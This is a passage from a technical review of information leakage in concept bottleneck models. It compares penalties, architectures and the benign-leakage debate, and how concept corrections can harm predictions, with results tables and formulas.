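The evidence on leakage comes mainly from the Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores. On the bird dataset, either version of the penalty lowered the soft joint model's oracle score from 0.047 to 0.020 and its niche score from 0.66 to 0.62. IntCEM's oracle score fell from 0.087 to about 0.061. The hard independent model, whose label predictor never trains on predicted values, hardly changed. Its oracle score was 0.038 without the penalty and 0.036 and 0.037 with the two versions.

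Half the OIS is the typical difference between a predicted concept's AUC and the true concept's. In the soft joint model, that difference fell from 0.023 to 0.010, and both figures are small. Because OIS measures the size of the difference but not its direction, the drop could mean either that the predicted values reveal less extra information or that they miss less of what they should reveal.

Removing concepts had a larger effect than the penalty. When the researchers removed the half of the bird concepts most informative about the species, the soft joint model's score rose to 0.163 without a penalty and 0.133 with one. The penalised model with half the concepts scored almost three times as high as the unpenalised model with all of them.

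The scores for the other two datasets, AwA2 and aPY, are hard to use. Without the penalty, the autoregressive model and ProbCBM have the same scores on AwA2 as on the birds in every column. The average scores for aPY are all within 0.1 points (out of 100) of those for AwA2, which is surprising because the two datasets have different images and concepts.

A more basic test is whether the penalty reduced the quantity it penalises. The concept values held less information about the image in IntCEM, but more in the soft joint model, even though that model's oracle impurity score had fallen by more than half. The researchers explain that ordinary models "over-compress" and lose useful features, while theirs keep what matters for the label. If so, the lower impurity didn't come from compression. The comparison is also uncertain, because an ordinary model adds no noise to its concept values, and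 estimates of the information in such values depend heavily on the method.

### Corrections with useless concepts

The researchers also replaced some of the bird concepts with random ones and measured how the soft joint model responded to corrections. The table gives its label accuracy averaged over all stages, from correcting one group of concepts to correcting all of them.

| Random concepts | No penalty | IB_B | IB_E |
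|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 | 51.3% | 53.1% | 60.1% |
| 16 | 50.7% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| 32 | 46.1% | 52.9% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 32.1% | 30.5% | 29.3% |

With a clean concept list, the penalised models did about 10 points better, which is the paper's best evidence of a practical benefit. Their advantage shrank as the list got worse and disappeared once 64 of the 112 concepts were random. The paper presents this sensitivity as useful because it could help a designer choose between two sets of annotations.

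These figures seem noisy, because IB_B did worse with 8 random concepts than with 16. They are also hard to reconcile with the other results. The paper reports that accuracy rises steadily as people correct the penalised models, but the 65.6% average is below the 72.7% that the same kind of model reached without corrections.

### The price when concepts are missing

A penalty that removes leakage has to lower accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, because the leaked information was making up for the missing concepts. In Almudévar and colleagues' shape test, blocking leakage with binary concepts reduced accuracy by about three quarters, and a penalty that removed all the extra information would reduce it by roughly as much.

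Espinosa Zarlenga found a similar loss of accuracy on the birds with 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained soft model, which leaks very little, predicted the right species 47.6% of the time. A model with a side channel of 500 unnamed values, trained with his intervention-based loss, reached 73.3% with nearly the same concept accuracy. He accepts that the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues may help keep each concept's information in its own place, but he doesn't think eliminating leakage is worth losing 26 points of accuracy.

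*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* gives impurity scores for its shortened concept lists but no label accuracy, so its results don't show whether the penalised models lost accuracy. Its objective favours keeping leaked information about the label, since at a β of 0.5 the reward for each leaked bit is twice the penalty. The case for the narrower penalty depends less on the disputed scores, because Almudévar and colleagues also estimated directly how much the concept values reveal about features outside the list.

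## Can a model's architecture block leakage?

A model trained with a penalty on leakage may still leak if leakage raises accuracy enough, but it can't leak through a route that its architecture removes. Researchers have built models that don't label unfamiliar images, confine soft concepts to marked branches of a decision tree, restrict which concepts can affect which classes, or explicitly represent the links between concepts. Each design blocks only some routes, and those that block the most tend to lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete.

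### Rejecting unfamiliar images

*GlanceNets* treats an image as the result of underlying factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. A concept value is aligned with a factor if it changes only when that factor changes, and always in the same direction. A value for "size" that also shifted with shape wouldn't be aligned, even if it predicted size perfectly.

A GlanceNet learns its values with a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Concept annotations tie some of the numbers to named factors, and only those numbers reach the label predictor. The decoder uses the others to reproduce details that have no name. On three image collections, with annotations for between 1% and 100% of the training images, GlanceNets were better aligned than ordinary concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons, and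 label accuracy was comparable in 14.

The model also checks whether an image resembles its training data. It stores a typical point for each class and rejects an image that lies too far from all of them or that the decoder reconstructs poorly. A GlanceNet trained on 4s and 5s rejects a 3 because it lies far from both classes, and an 8 because the decoder can't reconstruct it. The researchers set the thresholds so that about 95% of training images pass.

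In the parity test, the GlanceNet's low leakage score came almost entirely from its rejection step. The researchers score leakage as twice the distance between a model's accuracy and 50%, so an ordinary model with 64% accuracy scores 28%. The GlanceNet scored about 2% with rejection and about 30% without it. Rejection lowered the score because the GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test images, and the researchers gave each rejected image a random label.

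A test with computer-drawn shapes gave a similar result. The shapes' positions hardly varied in the training images, but the test label depended on position. Leakage was 80% for an ordinary model, 98% for a GlanceNet without rejection and negligible for the full version, which rejected almost every test image.

Rejection can't stop leakage on familiar images. The cat and dog code appears in the kind of images that the classifier learned from, so those images would all pass the check. Perfect alignment would rule out the code, but the training doesn't guarantee perfect alignment outside the paper's assumptions. One assumption is that no named factor affects another, although the factors may be correlated.

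Rejection also leaves the user without an answer for unusual images, where a correction might help most. MixCEM, the 2025 model with a gate, reduces the extra information for these images instead of rejecting them. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), a later paper by the GlanceNets group, adds that a user needs concepts that match her own vocabulary as well as the factors behind the data. It also lists the need for a moderate number of annotations as a drawback.

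### Confining leakage to marked branches

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but confine it to places where a user can find it. Their label predictor is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends in leaves that each give an answer. They build it in three steps:

1. Train a concept predictor, and separately grow a tree that predicts the label from the true binary concepts.
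2. For the training images in each leaf, replace the true values of the concepts on the path to that leaf with predicted probabilities. Leave the other concepts binary.
3. Try to split the leaf further, with the same minimum number of images per leaf as before.

All the images in a leaf share the true values of the concepts on its path. If a probability for one of those concepts can split the leaf, it must carry information that the true value lacks.

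For example, Ragkousis and Parbhoo trained a model on 45 of the 112 bird concepts, and red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers ended up in the same leaf. The added branch separated them at a 70% probability of a solid breast pattern, with red-bellied woodpeckers below it and most red-headed ones above. This may be because, in photographs, red-headed woodpeckers have a plain white breast, while red-bellied ones often have orange spots.

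The information gained from the split measures the leakage:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \approx H_{\text{leaf}} - \big(p_1 H_1 + p_2 H_2\big),$$

where H_leaf is the entropy of the labels in the leaf, H₁ and H₂ are the entropies in the two groups after the split, and p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the images. Suppose the leaf holds 30 photographs of each woodpecker, and 27 red-headed ones lie above the threshold while everything else lies below it. The uncertainty about the species falls from 1 bit to 0.24 bits, so the split has leaked 0.76 bits.

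Leakage can be uneven, as a smaller tree shows. The tree distinguishes handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s by their length, thickness and width, each divided into ranges such as "large". Only three of its 15 leaves could be split further using probabilities from a separately trained concept predictor. Ragkousis and Parbhoo then repeated the procedure with probabilities from a jointly trained model. The table shows five of the leaves.

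| Leaf | Accuracy, hard tree | Accuracy, sequential branches | Leakage, bits | Accuracy, joint branches | Leakage, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.8% | 45.8% | 0.054 and 0.006 | 60.5% | 0.191 and 0.191 |
| 7 | 37.4% | 41.7% | 0.111 | 37.4% | no split |
| 9 | 52.6% | 52.6% | no split | 90.7% | 0.795 |
| 13 | 39.2% | 39.2% | no split | 82.0% | 0.931 |
| 14 | 44.9% | 57.7% | 0.230 | 80.7% | 0.968 |

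In leaf 14, the sequential branch splits the digits by the probability that their length is "large". This probability may partly reflect how long a digit is within the range. If so, a finer length concept could replace the soft branch. The joint branches leak far more, probably because joint training had already encoded the label in the probabilities.

The amount of leakage the method finds also depends on the minimum leaf size. In a tree that predicted whether intensive-care patients would survive, a minimum of 150 patients per leaf produced a soft branch for patients with moderate kidney problems. With a minimum of 70, the tree could split the same patients by the condition of their heart and circulation, and the soft branch disappeared. The larger minimum had made information available from a true concept look like leakage. With a minimum of 30, new soft branches linked greater certainty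 of severe kidney problems to a better chance of survival. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take such implausible rules as a sign of noisy annotations.

Confining leakage this way loses most of the accuracy that leakage adds. On the 45 bird concepts, the hard tree was 46.5% accurate. Adding sequential branches raised this to 47.4%, whereas a tree that used probabilities throughout reached 55.6%. With joint branches, accuracy was 56.6%.

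Correcting a concept can still lead to a wrong prediction inside a marked branch. If a user confirms that a red-bellied woodpecker has a solid breast, the value becomes 1 and the branch predicts "red-headed". A user who knows where the soft branches are can avoid this by using the hard tree instead, which would predict the more common species in that leaf. Ragkousis and Parbhoo didn't test corrections.

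### Restricting which concepts can affect a class

Even binary concepts that nobody chose for the task can help to predict the label, as the random concepts of Mahinpei and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a model should use only concepts relevant to each class. Their model, SupCBM, has no trained label predictor. Instead, a fixed table of 0s and 1s records which concepts belong to which class, and a class's score is the sum of its concepts' probabilities:

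$$\ell_j = \sum_i \hat{c}_i\, T_{ij},$$

where T_ij is 1 if concept i belongs to class j.

The concepts have two levels. GPT-4 lists five visible parts for each class, such as "beak", and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed". For each training image, CLIP selects the two best descriptions of each part from the list for the image's true class, so the image gets ten positive concept annotations. Training then adjusts the concept predictor to match these annotations and to give the true class the highest score.

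Concepts that two classes share cancel out when the model compares their scores. If A and B are the sets of concepts that belong only to classes a and b, then

$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \sum_{i \in A} \hat{c}_i - \sum_{i \in B} \hat{c}_i.$$

This blocks the cat and dog code. If both animals have only "fur" and "tail", their scores are always equal, whatever the decimals. Every weight is 0 or 1, so the weights can't amplify the difference between the two values as a weight of 300 could.

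The argument has a gap when only one class has a concept of its own. Suppose the list for cats is "fur" and "tail", and the list for dogs adds "floppy ears". Sun and colleagues expect the two scores to be equal for a picture of a cat, but this requires the probability of floppy ears to be exactly 0. Otherwise the dog score is always higher, and the model can never answer "cat".

A larger problem is that a concept belonging to a single class can become a code for that class. The annotation procedure looks for a concept only in images of classes that have it on their list, and the label loss also trains the concept predictor. De Santis and colleagues found that a similar annotation rule let VLG-CBM learn "bird pizza" as a sign of one species. There is some reason to suspect the same fault in SupCBM, because its accuracy was close to that of a classifier that used the image features directly.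 SupCBM reached 86.0% on the birds, against 86.4% for the classifier, and was slightly more accurate on CIFAR10.

The test that Sun and colleagues used can't show whether SupCBM prevents leakage. They removed the most important concepts and treated a faster fall in accuracy as a sign of less leakage. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest. A model with random concepts lost accuracy slowly because it spread its information over many values. But removing a concept that had become a code for a class would also make accuracy fall quickly. Also, although the paper's title refers to hard models, SupCBM adds up soft probabilities.

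*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* presents CREAM, a model whose designer specifies the permitted links in a graph. CREAM removes all other connections from the network. In the paper's example of clothing pictures, "clothes" can affect the label only through "tops", which links to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts. Because the graph can include links between concepts, correcting "clothes" can also update "tops".

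CREAM restricts the connections but not the information each value carries. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all depend on the value for "tops", so if that value is soft, small differences in it could still tell them apart. The paper reports that its models can avoid leakage, which it measures as accuracy above the best possible from the true concepts. A model with many concept errors could leak without exceeding that limit. When the concept list is incomplete, CREAM can add a side channel, with a penalty for relying on it too much.

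In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) apply a similar restriction to models that take their concepts from CLIP. They group the classes into a tree and give each branching point its own concepts. A picture of a cat might first go to "animals" and then to "domesticated animals", so concepts for telling vehicles apart should have little effect on the answer. In the flat model they used for comparison, the concepts "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" contributed to the prediction of a cat.

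A test of the design used random dictionary phrases in place of real concepts. Both kinds of model had 60 concepts for CIFAR10 and 400 for the bird dataset. The flat model with real concepts was LaBo.

| Model | CIFAR10, random | CIFAR10, real | Birds, random | Birds, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 89.2% | 90.9% | 52.2% | 65.1% |
| Tree | 76.5% | 91.6% | 47.1% | 65.7% |

The tree lowers accuracy with random phrases but not with real ones. With random phrases, it still reached 76.5% on CIFAR10, where guessing would give 10%. When Wang and Paschke gave each of the tree's four branching points as many random phrases as the flat model had in total, the two models' accuracies became nearly equal. A penalty that made the flat model use fewer concepts also lowered its accuracy with random phrases. The protection therefore seems to come mostly from using fewer concepts at each decision, as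 with a cap on the number of concepts per class. The concepts could still carry a code for cats and dogs at the branching point that separates them.

### Modelling the links between concepts

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a group of correlated concepts may need several corrections in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The autoregressive model of Havasi and colleagues avoids this problem, but it is slow.

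Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead predict all the logits together as a multivariate normal distribution. For each image, the network outputs a mean logit μ for every concept and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the logits vary together. The model samples logits from this distribution, uses them to sample binary concepts, and averages the label predictor's predictions over the samples, much like the hard model of Havasi and colleagues.

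When a user corrects a set of concepts S, the averages for the remaining concepts R change according to the standard formula for a normal distribution:

$$\bar{\mu}_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{RS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S),$$

where η′ is the logit that represents the user's answer. Suppose the average logits are −1 for "mainly yellow" and −0.5 for "yellow crown", both with variance 1 and with a covariance of 0.8. If the user confirms that the bird is mainly yellow and the model sets that logit to 2, it has risen by 3. The logit for the crown then rises by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, to 1.9, which raises its probability from about 38% to 87%.

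If the model already gives "mainly yellow" a logit of 4, setting η′ to a typical high value of 3 would lower the probability of a yellow crown, even though the user has just confirmed "mainly yellow". Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore choose a value of η′ that makes the user's answer more likely but stays within a 99% confidence region around the model's estimate.

Before the user corrected any concepts, this model identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a jointly trained hard model and 69.2% for the autoregressive one. The first few corrections helped it more than they helped the other models. The autoregressive model caught up only when the user had corrected nearly all the concepts, and it took about 15 times as long to make predictions. A drawback of the covariance matrix is that its size grows with the square of the number of concepts. It has 6,328 distinct entries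 for 112 concepts and about 398,000 for the 892 concepts in another test.

An update can also introduce errors. On CUB, the concepts of a species always occur together, so if a user correctly reports an unusual feature, the model may change other concepts that were already right. Vandenhirtz and colleagues acknowledge that people's corrections can be wrong, and that their method doesn't yet account for this.

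The study didn't measure leakage directly. Because the concept values are binary, small differences between probabilities don't reach the label predictor. But the concept and label predictors are trained jointly, so the label loss could still make some of the binary values encode information other than their concepts. Parisini and colleagues require separate training for a model to count as hard, so this model isn't hard by their definition.

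*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, from October 2026, retested the design with shortened concept lists. It also introduced a successor, Res-SCBM, which adds 20 unnamed binary values to the same normal distribution. The table gives label accuracy before corrections.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictor with true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
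| Hard bottleneck model | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic model | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |

On the animal dataset, the CEM was far more accurate than a predictor given the true concepts, so it must have used other information. The stochastic model was less accurate than that predictor on both datasets and did little better than the hard model. Joint training therefore doesn't seem to have created a strong code, although concept errors could hide a weak one. The results also show that modelling the links between concepts doesn't make up for missing concepts.

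Res-SCBM recovers the lost accuracy by reopening a side channel. Its unnamed values, unlike those in the side channel of Havasi and colleagues, can change when a user corrects a concept, through the same formula as before. Training also adds a loss that penalizes wrong labels after all the named concepts have been corrected. With this loss, correcting every named concept raised accuracy on the birds above 90%, while a version with 500 unnamed values trained without it hardly responded to corrections. The updates depend on the covariance between named and unnamed values. If training leaves it close to zero, the side channel barely changes whatever the user corrects.

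The papers used different tests, so the last column of this table is not a ranking.

| Design | Route closed | Form of concepts | With an incomplete concept list | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlanceNet | Labels for unfamiliar images | Soft | Unnamed factors can't help to predict the label | 2% leakage on parity, against about 30% without rejection |
| Tree with soft branches | Soft values outside marked branches | Hard, then soft | More leaves gain soft branches | Leakage located leaf by leaf, but no test of corrections |
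| SupCBM | Differences between shared concepts | Soft | A class with no concept of its own may never win | Fast fall in accuracy without the top concepts, which a class code could also cause |
| CREAM | Links that the designer rules out | Hard or soft | Optional side channel | Accuracy compared with the limit for true concepts |
| Concept Flow Model | Most influence from other branches' concepts | Soft | Scores can still carry missing information | 76.5% with random phrases, against 89.2% for a flat model |
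| Stochastic model | Small differences between probabilities | Hard, trained jointly | Loses about as much accuracy as a hard model | Accuracy below the limit for true concepts |
| Res-SCBM | The same, for named concepts only | Hard, trained jointly | Unnamed values recover the accuracy | Corrections work with 500 unnamed values if training includes the extra loss |

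## Is some leakage harmless or even necessary?

A model with an incomplete concept list needs information from outside the list to be as accurate as the input allows. In a 2026 ICML position paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that this information can be harmless if it stays separate from the concepts. In a paper a few months later, he and his co-authors proved that his conditions for harmless leakage don't stop corrections from doing damage.

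### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm, but objects to treating it as a defect that designers should always remove, because incomplete concept lists are normal in practice. He argues that taking concepts from a vision-language model doesn't solve the problem, since the resulting concept-based models still tend to be less accurate than networks without concepts. In specialised fields, there may be no vision-language model that covers the concepts. He also cites user studies in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. A designer with an incomplete list must therefore either let extra information through or give up on concept-based models for most real tasks.

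His other argument is that leaky models often respond well to corrections. On CUB with 22 concepts, concept embedding models and models with a small side channel responded about as well as or better than an independently trained soft model, which leaks very little. Other leaky models hardly responded or got worse. Leakage alone therefore doesn't determine whether corrections work, and he looked for what separates the two groups.

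He compares the problem with research on language models that uses sparse autoencoders, networks that pick out recognisable features from a model's internal activations. Researchers in that area accept that a model holds far more information than anyone can name, and they try to find the component that responds to a given concept.

### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. They are easiest to state for a hybrid model, which is a soft concept bottleneck model with extra unnamed values, together called R, alongside its concepts. An intervention changes a concept's value but not R.

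Sufficiency means that R supplies everything the input reveals about the label beyond the true concepts:

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C).$$

Localisation means that each concept's own value supplies what the true concept would add about the label:

$$I(Y;\hat{C}_i \mid R, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where the subscript −i means all the concepts except concept i.

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of furry cats, hairless cats, furry dogs and hairless dogs. The label identifies which of the four an animal is, and "fur" is the only concept. The true concept gives 1 bit of information about the label, and the species, which is not in the concept list, gives another. If the model predicts fur perfectly, both quantities should be 1 bit.

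| What the unnamed values reveal | Sufficiency, I(Y;R∣C) | Localisation, I(Y;Ĉ∣R) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Species | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Species and fur | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the last row, the label predictor can rely on R alone, so a user who corrects "fur" might see no change in the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the conditions describe where information is, but not how the label predictor uses it. A hybrid model can keep its concepts separate from its extra information and still not respond to corrections. He therefore considers benign leakage necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to be both accurate and correctable when concepts are missing.

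### The intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training loss. The intervention loss is the label loss after every concept has its true value. For a hybrid model it is

$$L_{\text{int}} = \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i, r(x_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

where r(x) stands for the unnamed values computed from the input. The usual label and concept losses remain. If the intervention loss had overwhelming weight and there were no unnamed values, the label predictor would learn only from true concepts, as in independent training.

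Minimising this loss maximises sufficiency. With the usual label loss and a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest average loss that a given R allows is

$$H(Y \mid C,R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C).$$

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by increasing I(Y;R|C), the left side of the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that a correction gives the label predictor exactly the true concepts and leaves R intact.

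This argument doesn't ensure localisation. In the example with the hairless animals, the intervention loss can reach zero whether R reveals only the species or both the species and fur. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation might follow anyway because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two equally good solutions. Under this hypothesis, a label predictor that already receives the true value of "fur" would use it, because that is simpler than learning to encode fur a second time in R.

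As evidence, he trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but no concept loss. During training, he overwrote 22 units in its second-to-last layer with true concept values. Correcting these units then improved the network's accuracy, and the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. That supports the hypothesis, but a leak-free model trained on the annotations reached 93.9%, which means that much of the information about the concepts was not in their assigned units.

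The loss also helped models that had ignored corrections or got worse when corrected, including a large hybrid model and a concept embedding model trained without RandInt. It adds about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model. In a test on photographs of 717 kinds of scene, with only about 20 examples of each, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the unnamed values at random during training to keep the model from memorising the examples.

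The results were less favourable where corrections overwrote the extra information. On the animal photographs with nine concepts, jointly trained soft models with the intervention loss started out more accurate than the independent model, but their accuracy fell as he corrected their concepts. His defence of leakage therefore applies mainly to designs that keep the extra information where corrections don't overwrite it.

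### A hybrid model with 500 unnamed values

The main test, mentioned earlier, compares an independently trained model with a hybrid model that has 500 unnamed values. Both models use the 22 bird concepts.

| Model | Label accuracy | Average concept AUC | Top-five weights shared with a leak-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent soft model | 47.6% | 93.9% | 4.45 |
| Hybrid, with intervention loss | 73.3% | 93.7% | 4.31 |
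| Hybrid, without intervention loss | – | – | 2.01 |

The last column compares the models' linear label predictors. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights and counted how many also appeared on the leak-free model's list. Two leak-free models that started from different random values shared 4.45 inputs on average. The hybrid model's 4.31 is nearly as high, although it has 522 inputs and five picked at random would share only about 0.05 with the leak-free list. The result also held for other list lengths. He concludes that the hybrid model uses concepts much as the leak-free model does, and asks why anyone should call only the leak-free one interpretable.

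The overlap shows that the concepts with the largest weights are mostly the same, but not how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together. Suppose the five largest weights are each 2 and belong to concepts with a value of 1, so they add 10 to a species' score. If each of the 500 unnamed values is 1 or −1 and has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, matching the value's sign, together they add 50, even though none of their weights is among the five largest.

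The ranking also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A concept value lies between 0 and 1, but an unnamed value has no fixed range. If the network doubled every unnamed value and halved the weight on each, the predictions would stay the same, but the unnamed values would rank lower.

The accuracies are better evidence about what the model relies on. The hybrid model was 25.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying species than the leak-free model, although it predicted the concepts no better. The extra accuracy must come from the unnamed values, except for any that comes from information joint training may have encoded in the decimals of the named ones. Either way, a user would not find the reason for the improvement among the 22 concepts.

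The comparison also exaggerates how much the missing concepts reduce accuracy. Parisini and colleagues found that the true values of the same 22 concepts give 83.6% accuracy, 36 points more than the leak-free model achieved with its predicted values. The missing concepts account for the 16 points between 83.6% and 100%. Most of the leak-free model's errors must come from imperfect concept predictions and from a label predictor that never learned to handle them. The unnamed values probably make up for many of these errors as well as for the missing concepts. However, a model that works from the photograph alone may be unable to reach 83.6% without leakage, since the class-level labels include features that the photograph doesn't show.

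### Switching off the side channel

A more direct test is to remove the side channel and see whether the answer changes. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, replace the unnamed values with ones that don't depend on the image, for instance by averaging over those from the training images. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the predicted label stays the same:

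$$\mathrm{SIS} = P(\hat{y}_{\text{with}} = \hat{y}_{\text{without}}).$$

A score of 1 means that the side channel never changes the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga didn't report this score, but his accuracies suggest an upper limit. If the hybrid model with its side channel off did no better than the leak-free model, turning the channel off would change at least 25.7% of the hybrid's answers, so its score would be at most 0.74.

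Debot and Marra tested several designs on photographs of celebrities and on pairs of handwritten digits, where the label is the sum of the digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. They did so even on the digits, where the concepts determine the label and some label predictors were flexible enough to compute it from them. This reliance wasn't necessary, but training left the models free to use whatever helped.

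They also added a penalty for differences between the answers with and without the side channel. With the penalty, flexible label predictors could add the digits accurately from the concepts alone. Linear ones couldn't, because the task is not linear, so they were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. A side channel can therefore make up for a label predictor that is too simple, as well as for missing concepts.

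On the celebrity photographs, many of the ten largest weights in a linear label predictor for "young" belonged to unnamed values when the model was trained without the penalty. With the penalty, the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair, and most of the total weight moved to the concepts too. Accuracy was 84.8% with the penalty and 84.9% without it, so in this case the model had relied on its side channel for almost no benefit.

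Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still get much of its information from the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the claim that leakage makes models less interpretable is unfalsifiable because nobody has defined interpretability in a measurable way. This score is one measurable definition. It covers only part of what people mean by interpretability, but a leaky model can clearly fail to meet it.

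### What a clinician needs to know

The strongest objection to benign leakage is that it leaves users unsure what a model's answer takes into account. In Parisini and colleagues' example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy while also receiving a hidden signal about whether the cancer has spread. Suppose a doctor has a scan showing that it has. If the model uses only the named concepts, she knows its recommendation doesn't account for the spread and can adjust for it. If the model leaks, she can't tell whether the recommendation already accounts for the spread, so she might count the same fact twice or wrongly assume the model has included it.

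Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions either. But this confuses the prediction with the correct answer. The named concepts determine what a leak-free model recommends, even though they don't determine the right treatment. The doctor can therefore see exactly what the recommendation is based on, even when it is wrong.

His better reply is that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the leak-free alternative may be much less accurate. A doctor might reasonably prefer a model that is right 73% of the time to one that is right 48%, even if she understands it less well. How much accuracy is worth giving up depends on whether she can catch the model's errors, which none of these experiments measured.

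He also sets aside the worry that leaked information may be a spurious clue, such as a mark left by one hospital's scanner, because all neural networks have this problem. That is true, but avoiding spurious clues is one of the main reasons to use a concept bottleneck in medicine.

A good response to corrections doesn't prove that a model is interpretable, as alignment leakage in concept embedding models showed. It is even weaker evidence when a model is trained with the intervention loss, because that loss trains the model on the same test researchers use to judge it.

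For high-risk uses, Parisini and colleagues recommend making sure that a model doesn't rely too much on unnamed values. A side channel that users can switch off would help a little. If the doctor switches the channel off and the recommendation changes, she knows that something unnamed affected it, but not what.

### How corrections can do harm under benign leakage

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues tested whether sufficiency and localisation make corrections safe. The group included both Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, a co-author of the paper by Parisini and colleagues. They define intervention harm as the increase in the average label loss when a person corrects a set of concepts S:

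$$\eta(S) = L(S) - L(\varnothing).$$

Here L(S) is the average loss after correcting the concepts in S, and L(∅) is the loss before any correction. The unnamed values stay fixed. The harm is full if S contains every concept and partial if it contains only some. Negative harm means the corrections helped.

They prove that the harm can be larger than any chosen number even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is as close to exact as one likes. The proof constructs an example, which can be illustrated with a model that predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. A fever adds 1 day, and a complication that isn't on the concept list adds 30. Each occurs in half the patients, independently of the other. The model gets the fever wrong for 1% of patients. It also has one unnamed value, R, which is 1 if the model predicts a fever or the patient has the complication, but not both.

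The label predictor infers that the complication is present when its two inputs differ. This always works before any correction, because R was computed from the predicted fever. The table shows a patient with both the fever and the complication who will stay 31 days, but whose fever the model has missed.

| | Fever value | R | Complication, as decoded | Predicted stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | Yes | 30 days |
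| After correction | 1 | 1 | No | 1 day |

The correction fixes an error of one day but causes an error of 30 days. Over all patients, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 9. In general, if the model gets the concept wrong with probability p and the complication adds b days, the correction raises the average squared error by (b² − 1)p, which grows without limit as b increases.

Localisation holds because it compares only amounts of information. Given R, the predicted fever adds 1 bit about the length of stay, exactly as much as the true fever adds on its own. But the label predictor also needs that bit to decode the complication. Sufficiency falls short by 0.08 bits out of 1, and the shortfall approaches zero as concept errors become rarer.

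Now suppose that R simply recorded the complication. Correcting the fever would then always help.

| What R records | Shortfall in sufficiency | Shortfall in localisation | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether exactly one of predicted fever and complication is present | 0.08 bits | 0 bits | 0.01 | 9 |
| The complication | 0 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.01 | 0 |

The harmful and harmless codes violate the conditions by the same amount, so a designer who accepts approximate values can't use the conditions to tell them apart. The intervention loss differs between the two codes because it measures the error after correction, so training with it would favour the harmless one. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to the definition of benign leakage than to the training method.

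The harm is unbounded only because the stays can become arbitrarily long. Relative to the variance of the stays, it is always below 4p, or 4% in this example. The same 1% of patients get a wrong prediction however long the stays are, but for a hospital planning its beds, an error of 30 days is much worse than an error of one.

### The monotonic loss

People seldom check every concept, so partial harm matters more in practice than full harm. The intervention loss doesn't directly limit it, because it considers only the state in which every concept is correct. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the label loss worse:

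$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\,\max\big(\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S,\; 0\big).$$

Here ℓ_S is the label loss for one example after correcting the concepts in S, and i is the next concept to correct. If correcting i raises the loss from 0.4 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.3. If the loss falls or stays the same, the penalty is zero. A long concept list has too many combinations to check, so each training batch uses a few chosen at random.

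The monotonic loss can change the unnamed values and the label predictor, but the researchers block it from changing the concept predictions. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

They first tried both losses on synthetic data with five named concepts and two to 15 hidden ones, checking all 120 orders in which a person could correct the five. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. With the intervention loss, correcting all five concepts helped on average, but partial corrections could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone was less effective than the intervention loss at reducing harm from correcting all five. That harm was greater, and harmful orders were more common, when the label depended more on the hidden concepts.

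For the bird data, they made 80 lists of 50 attributes and trained hybrid models with 32 unnamed values on CLIP features. They used the original per-image labels and sampled 512 correction orders.

| Training | Label accuracy | Mean squared concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | 77.9% | 0.141 |
| Intervention loss | 78.2% | 0.156 |
| Both losses | 78.1% | 0.146 |

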